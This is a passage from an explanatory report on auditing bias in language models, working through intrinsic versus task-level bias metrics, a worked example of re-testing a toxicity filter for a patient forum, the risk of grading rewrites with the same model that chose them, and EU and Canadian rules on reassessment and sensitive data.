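Across hundreds of trained systems, a lower WEAT score did not reliably predict less bias in the task. The two measures were positively correlated, to a moderately high degree, in a handful of conditions, but in most they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues urged researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

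The two measures may have looked at different biases, since WEAT's standard lists cover careers, maths, science, family and art, while WinoBias covers 40 occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the task tests. The correlations with WinoBias were now moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection were still close to zero.

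This reply narrows the original finding by showing that an intrinsic score can predict bias in a task when both concern the same words and the task depends directly on their associations, as pronoun resolution does. That helps only if the auditor already knows the task and its vocabulary. Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F1 gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, so the paper warns against using WEAT in place of the task test.

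*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that agreement between bias measures depends on the dataset. An earlier study had reported a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and bias in a task, but it had used the same dataset for both. When *Choose Your Lenses* computed the intrinsic measure on WinoBias instead, one measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the other.

The original experiments used simple word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argued that a more complex model was unlikely to restore a relationship that was missing in a simple one. This was a guess, but later work gives it some support. For example, in Steed and colleagues' regression on RoBERTa, the pretrained model's bias about occupations did not predict the classifier's. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews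 the literature and reaches a similar position, noting that different intrinsic measures can disagree and that a change in an intrinsic score can leave a model's later behaviour unchanged.

### What an intrinsic audit can establish

An intrinsic audit can provide evidence of representational harm, which is harm from how a model portrays a group. If a model consistently gives stereotyped sentences a higher probability across well-constructed test items, several wordings and reversed attributes, it has learned the stereotyped association. This matters even if nobody uses the model to make decisions, because text that depicts women as bad at science can itself do harm.

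How much harm a model does depends on what it writes in practice. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten sentences, which it might never produce itself. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish such paired sentences from tests in which the model completes a text or answers a question, and they consider text completion closer to real use. An audit of a chat model should include completion or question-answering tests, because users see the model's answers rather than its probabilities.

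A clearly high score on sound items is a reason to investigate, but a score near 50 is much weaker evidence that a model is fair, since noisy items, opposing preferences or a narrow choice of stereotypes can all produce it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar warn about such false negatives, and Nangia and colleagues cautioned from the start that a low score on CrowS-Pairs does not show that a model is unbiased. The CrowS-Pairs items also reflect stereotypes familiar in the United States, so the score measures little about caste bias in India, for instance.

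The result applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. After fine-tuning, the model may cause harm in a form that the audit didn't measure. An employer who uses it to screen CVs needs to know how often it overlooks qualified women, and a forum's moderators need to know how often it removes harmless posts by Black users, but they can't calculate either rate from a StereoSet score.

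## Re-testing and re-mitigating a model for a new use

Whoever adopts a model for a new use has to measure its errors on local text and, if it makes more errors for some groups than others, correct it again. Neither a stereotype benchmark nor a good result on the model's original site can show how often it will make mistakes on that text.

Suppose a social network has a toxicity filter that hides posts automatically. Its developers have debiased it by adding harmless comments about religion, race and sexual orientation to the training data. A charity wants to use the filter on its forum for people with long-term illnesses. "Psycho" and "junkie" were nearly always insults on the network, but somebody on the forum may write "I feel like a psycho on these tablets" or describe their years as a junkie. The developers never balanced those words with harmless examples, because their list of groups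 didn't include people with mental illness or addiction.

### Naming the harm and the groups

The charity starts with how the filter's mistakes could harm its members. A patient goes without an answer if the filter hides a harmless question about side effects, and people who came for support get insulted if it misses abuse. The charity needs to measure both the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless posts that the filter hides, and the share of abusive posts that it misses, because a change that lowers one often raises the other.

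Then it has to choose the groups. Some are people the posts mention, such as those with a mental illness, HIV or obesity. Others are authors, such as patients who write in African American English (AAE) or in English as a second language. Anyone can identify the first kind by reading posts, but identifying the second usually requires information about the author. Moderators and patients should help with this list, since they know what members write about and what upsets them.

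### Collecting and labelling posts

A team can't calculate the filter's false positive rate from flagged posts alone, because the calculation also requires the harmless posts that the filter didn't flag. The team could take a random sample of posts to estimate the overall rates, then search for more posts about each group. Searching is quick but skews the sample. A search for "schizophrenia" will miss a post containing "my voices are back", and the filter may treat that post quite differently from the ones the search finds.

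Before anyone looks at results, the charity should set some posts aside for the final test and use the rest to correct the filter. It should split the posts by author, because otherwise the same person's favourite phrases will appear in both sets and make the final test easier than real use.

The labels need as much care as the posts. Patients joke about their own illnesses, and an outsider may mistake the joke for abuse. At least two people who know the forum should judge each post, without seeing the filter's score. Correcting labels reduced bias against AAE in training data, but wrong labels in a test set do a different kind of damage. Suppose the filter flags 10% of harmless posts in every group and catches 90% of abuse. If 5% of the posts labelled harmless in one group are really abusive, the measured FPR for that group will be:

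0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

The charity would see a gap of four points and might try to correct a bias that doesn't exist.

### How many posts the test needs

Suppose the filter flags 10% of harmless posts in general, and the charity wants to find out whether it flags 15% of those about mental illness. A standard formula gives the number of harmless posts it needs from each of the two groups:

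n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means that if there is no gap, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that if the gap is real, the test will find it 80% of the time. So:

n = 2.80² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

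The size of the gap matters most, because the formula divides by its square.

| FPR, other posts | FPR, posts about the group | Harmless posts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12.5% | about 2,500 |

Finding 680 harmless posts about diabetes would be easy on such a forum. But if only 1% of posts concern schizophrenia, and 95% of those are harmless, somebody would have to read about 72,000 posts to find 680, which is nearly five months' worth at 500 new posts a day. Groups that combine two characteristics, such as Black patients with schizophrenia, are rarer still.

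Adding posts to the comparison group helps a little. With ten times as many posts in that group, the charity needs about 430 posts about schizophrenia instead of 680. But it still needs at least about 400, however many comparison posts it adds, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rare group.

Testing many groups requires more data. If the charity tests ten groups at the 5% level and the filter treats them all equally, it still has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each group at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the required sample size from 680 to about 1,160.

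A small forum may never collect that many posts. It can still test, but it should report the range of gaps that fit the data and shouldn't treat an unclear result as evidence that there is no gap. With 100 harmless posts per group, a measured gap of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14 points.

### What an overall score hides

Checking the filter's accuracy on a random sample of posts would take much less work, but it could miss a large rise in errors on one topic. If 100 of 10,000 test posts concern schizophrenia and the filter's error rate on them doubles from 10% to 20%, that adds only ten errors, and overall accuracy falls by just a tenth of a percentage point.

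In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) concluded that overall test scores, the usual check on whether debiasing damages a model, consistently underestimate how much performance the model loses. They debiased BERT in three ways while fine-tuning it on nine standard language tasks, then compared its scores on all the test examples with its scores on those containing gendered words or occupations.

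Gender-swap augmentation, for example, lowered BERT's score on matching duplicate questions by 0.21 points overall, but by 0.69 points on examples with female words. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, another method raised the overall score by 0.42 points even though it lowered the score on examples with female words by 0.14 points.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. A drop of 0.81 points on the 187 film-review sentences with female words amounts to one or two sentences. In one task, Kaneko and colleagues also counted male words in 5,371 of 5,463 examples, an oddly high number that may come from matching the "he" inside "the". Still, their advice to score the relevant examples separately is sound, and the arithmetic for the forum supports it.

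### Correcting the filter, then grading the correction

Suppose the filter wrongly flags 105 of 700 harmless posts about mental illness (15%) and 70 of 700 other harmless posts (10%). The 95% interval for the gap is about 1.5 to 8.5 points, so the bias is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

The charity could fine-tune the filter on harmless local posts about mental illness. If the network also offers a model that it debiased upstream, the charity could start from that, since such corrections sometimes partly carry over. It should then run the old and new versions on the same posts from the final test set, which takes fewer posts than testing each version on a separate sample. If the new version stops wrongly flagging 7% of the harmless posts and starts wrongly flagging another 2%, about 280 harmless posts are enough to detect the five-point improvement. The charity should also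 check the results for other groups and the share of abuse missed.

The charity can use the final test set only once. If ten corrected versions are equally good, and each one's measured false positive rate is off by a random error of typically two points, the best-looking version will seem about three points better than it really is, because the charity picked the luckiest result. It should therefore choose between versions using the posts it set aside for correction, then test only the chosen version on the final set.

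The same problem arises when a language model acts as the judge. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that three language models had written for particular audiences. The messages formed 660 pairs that differed only in the audience's gender and 1,980 comparisons between age groups. Islam aimed to make the messages in each pair more alike by rewriting them.

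In one experiment, a language model proposed rewrites of messages and another, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored them. A rewrite was accepted only if it improved DeepSeek's score, so that score was bound to improve whether or not the messages did. To check whether the improvement was real, Islam had the results rated by two other models, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, which had not helped to write or choose the rewrites. For the simplest rewriting policy, Gemma's ratings showed a clear improvement in three of four comparisons, and Olmo's did in all four. DeepSeek's score alone could not have shown that most of the improvement would also appear in other models' ratings.

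A second experiment shows that the choice of measure matters as well as the choice of judge. The target was the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), a score based on how much a message uses the language of agency, certainty and command. The gap for a pair of messages A and B is:

PBI gap = |PBI(A) − PBI(B)|

Rule-based edits cut the average gap, measured by the PBI, from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age. Two methods that used a language model also reduced the gap. Gemma and Olmo then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. Under both judges, all three methods increased the average difference, by between 0.03 and 0.10. A developer who checked only the PBI would have reported a large improvement and missed this increase.

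These increases are small, and Islam warns that they don't show what a human reader would notice. The study also edited finished messages, not training data, so it isn't direct evidence about debiasing training data. Its findings about grading still apply to both kinds of editing. For instance, if the charity uses a language model to relabel its training posts, that model shouldn't also label the final test set, because it would make the same mistakes there and the test would count them as correct.

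An independent judge can still be unreliable. Olmo's ratings were higher than Gemma's by as much as 0.78 on some questions, far more than the rewriting policies changed them, so comparing a "before" score from one judge with an "after" score from the other would be useless. Both models' ratings also correlated only weakly (0.21 to 0.35) with those of the study's one human annotator. For the forum, labels from patients and moderators are a better standard than a second model's ratings.

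### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To test for bias against a group of authors, the charity has to know who belongs to the group. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to the glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health. Gender and age are not on the list. Many posts on a patient forum are already sensitive because they contain health information, even if nobody has labelled the author.

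The EU's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. These providers are companies that supply AI for uses such as recruitment or education. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, extended that legal basis to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI. The stated reason is that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and can arise in systems that are not high-risk.

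A forum's toxicity filter is probably not high-risk, so the charity would rely on this extension. It could use sensitive data only where strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It would also have to meet six conditions, in addition to ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
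- The charity limits re-use of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the charity documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The charity deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

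Under these conditions, the charity should try artificial sentences first. These may be enough to show that the filter reacts to the word "bipolar", but they are less likely to show how it treats real posts by patients who write in AAE. The ban on sharing could make it hard to hire outside testers or to send posts to a commercial language model. If the charity has to delete the data after each correction, it will have to collect data again for the next re-test.

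The tight limits are deliberate. EU data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that the extension should stay strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The new provision removes a legal obstacle for organisations that want to look for bias, but it creates no duty to test, so the charity could adopt the filter without checking it.

### Official rules on reassessment

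Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must update an automated system's impact assessment after a significant modification. This applies to systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. Significant modifications include changing the population that the system affects and using it to deliver a different service. Security patches, regular maintenance and minor retraining don't count. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires scheduled reviews.

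The charity's move would meet both examples of a significant change, although the rule doesn't cover charities or forums. An impact assessment also identifies which further requirements apply, but doesn't measure error gaps.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Under *Article 43* (European Commission), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the provider's duties. Fixed dates in late 2027 and 2028 have replaced the original deadlines for high-risk systems.

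Some common changes are hard to classify as either routine maintenance or a substantial modification. Schnurr describes an employer that regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the tool's performance across demographic groups. The classification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

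In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second system that sets its alarms based on those scores. An update that makes the first system more accurate could make the second worse, even though the second hasn't changed. The forum could have the same problem if it automatically translated posts before filtering them and then switched to a new translation system.

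The amended Act also requires the original provider to help whoever takes over a high-risk system in this way. The provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The charity would probably have no right to this help, but it could ask for the same things in its contract with the network. It could tell from the network's list of identity terms alone that nobody had checked for bias about mental illness.

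### The case against repeating everything

Repeating the whole process after every change would take a lot of time. The charity needs 680 harmless posts for each of the five groups and the comparison group, or 4,080 labelled posts in total. If two people each spend half a minute on every post, labelling takes a combined 68 hours. Finding the posts can take longer than labelling them. For a single rare group, reading 72,000 posts at ten seconds each takes 200 hours. A small charity that had to do this every month would probably stop testing or give up the filter, which might leave its members worse off.

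Privacy is another reason to limit re-testing. In each new test, more people read patients' posts closely and may record the patients' ethnicity or sexual orientation. A leak of that data could do more harm than a small gap in false positive rates between groups.

Some corrections also partly survive further training. Jin and colleagues found this both with new posts from the same dataset and with other datasets, so later training on forum posts may not completely undo the charity's correction. Correcting the model again can lower its accuracy or make it more biased about another group.

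These are good reasons not to correct a model again automatically or run the largest possible test every time. They are much weaker reasons to skip testing altogether, because without a local test the charity can't know whether the network's correction still works for the new use. A small test with about 200 harmless posts per group would still detect a rise in FPR from 10% to 20%.

### A proposal for when to re-test

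The triggers in this table are a proposal, not an existing standard. They borrow from the official rules the ideas that a new population or purpose matters more than routine maintenance, and that nobody needs to repeat tests on anything a change hasn't affected. Schnurr finds the second idea in the EU's general guide to product rules.

A full re-test repeats every step above, from naming the harms to the final test on unused posts. A partial re-test runs the new version on existing labelled posts that the charity may lawfully keep, plus a small new sample for the groups most likely to be affected.

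| Change | Proposed re-test |
|---|---|
| New population, site or kind of text | Full |
| New task, or more serious consequences (suspending members instead of hiding posts) | Full |
| New underlying pretrained model | Full |
| Fine-tuning on data from a new source, or with new annotators or label definitions | Full |
| Fine-tuning on more data from the same source, with the same labelling rules | Partial |
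| New threshold for flagging posts | Partial, on existing labelled posts |
| Change to another system that supplies the text | Partial |
| New slang, or a run of complaints from one group | Partial, for that group |
| A year without any other trigger | Partial, on recent posts |
| Security patch or new hosting | None, if the outputs stay the same |

The charity should decide in advance which partial re-test results would require a full re-test, such as a gap of more than five points or a clear rise in missed abuse. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It also needs to replace its stored posts from time to time, because a filter that developers keep adjusting against the same few hundred posts will eventually do better on them than on patients' current posts.
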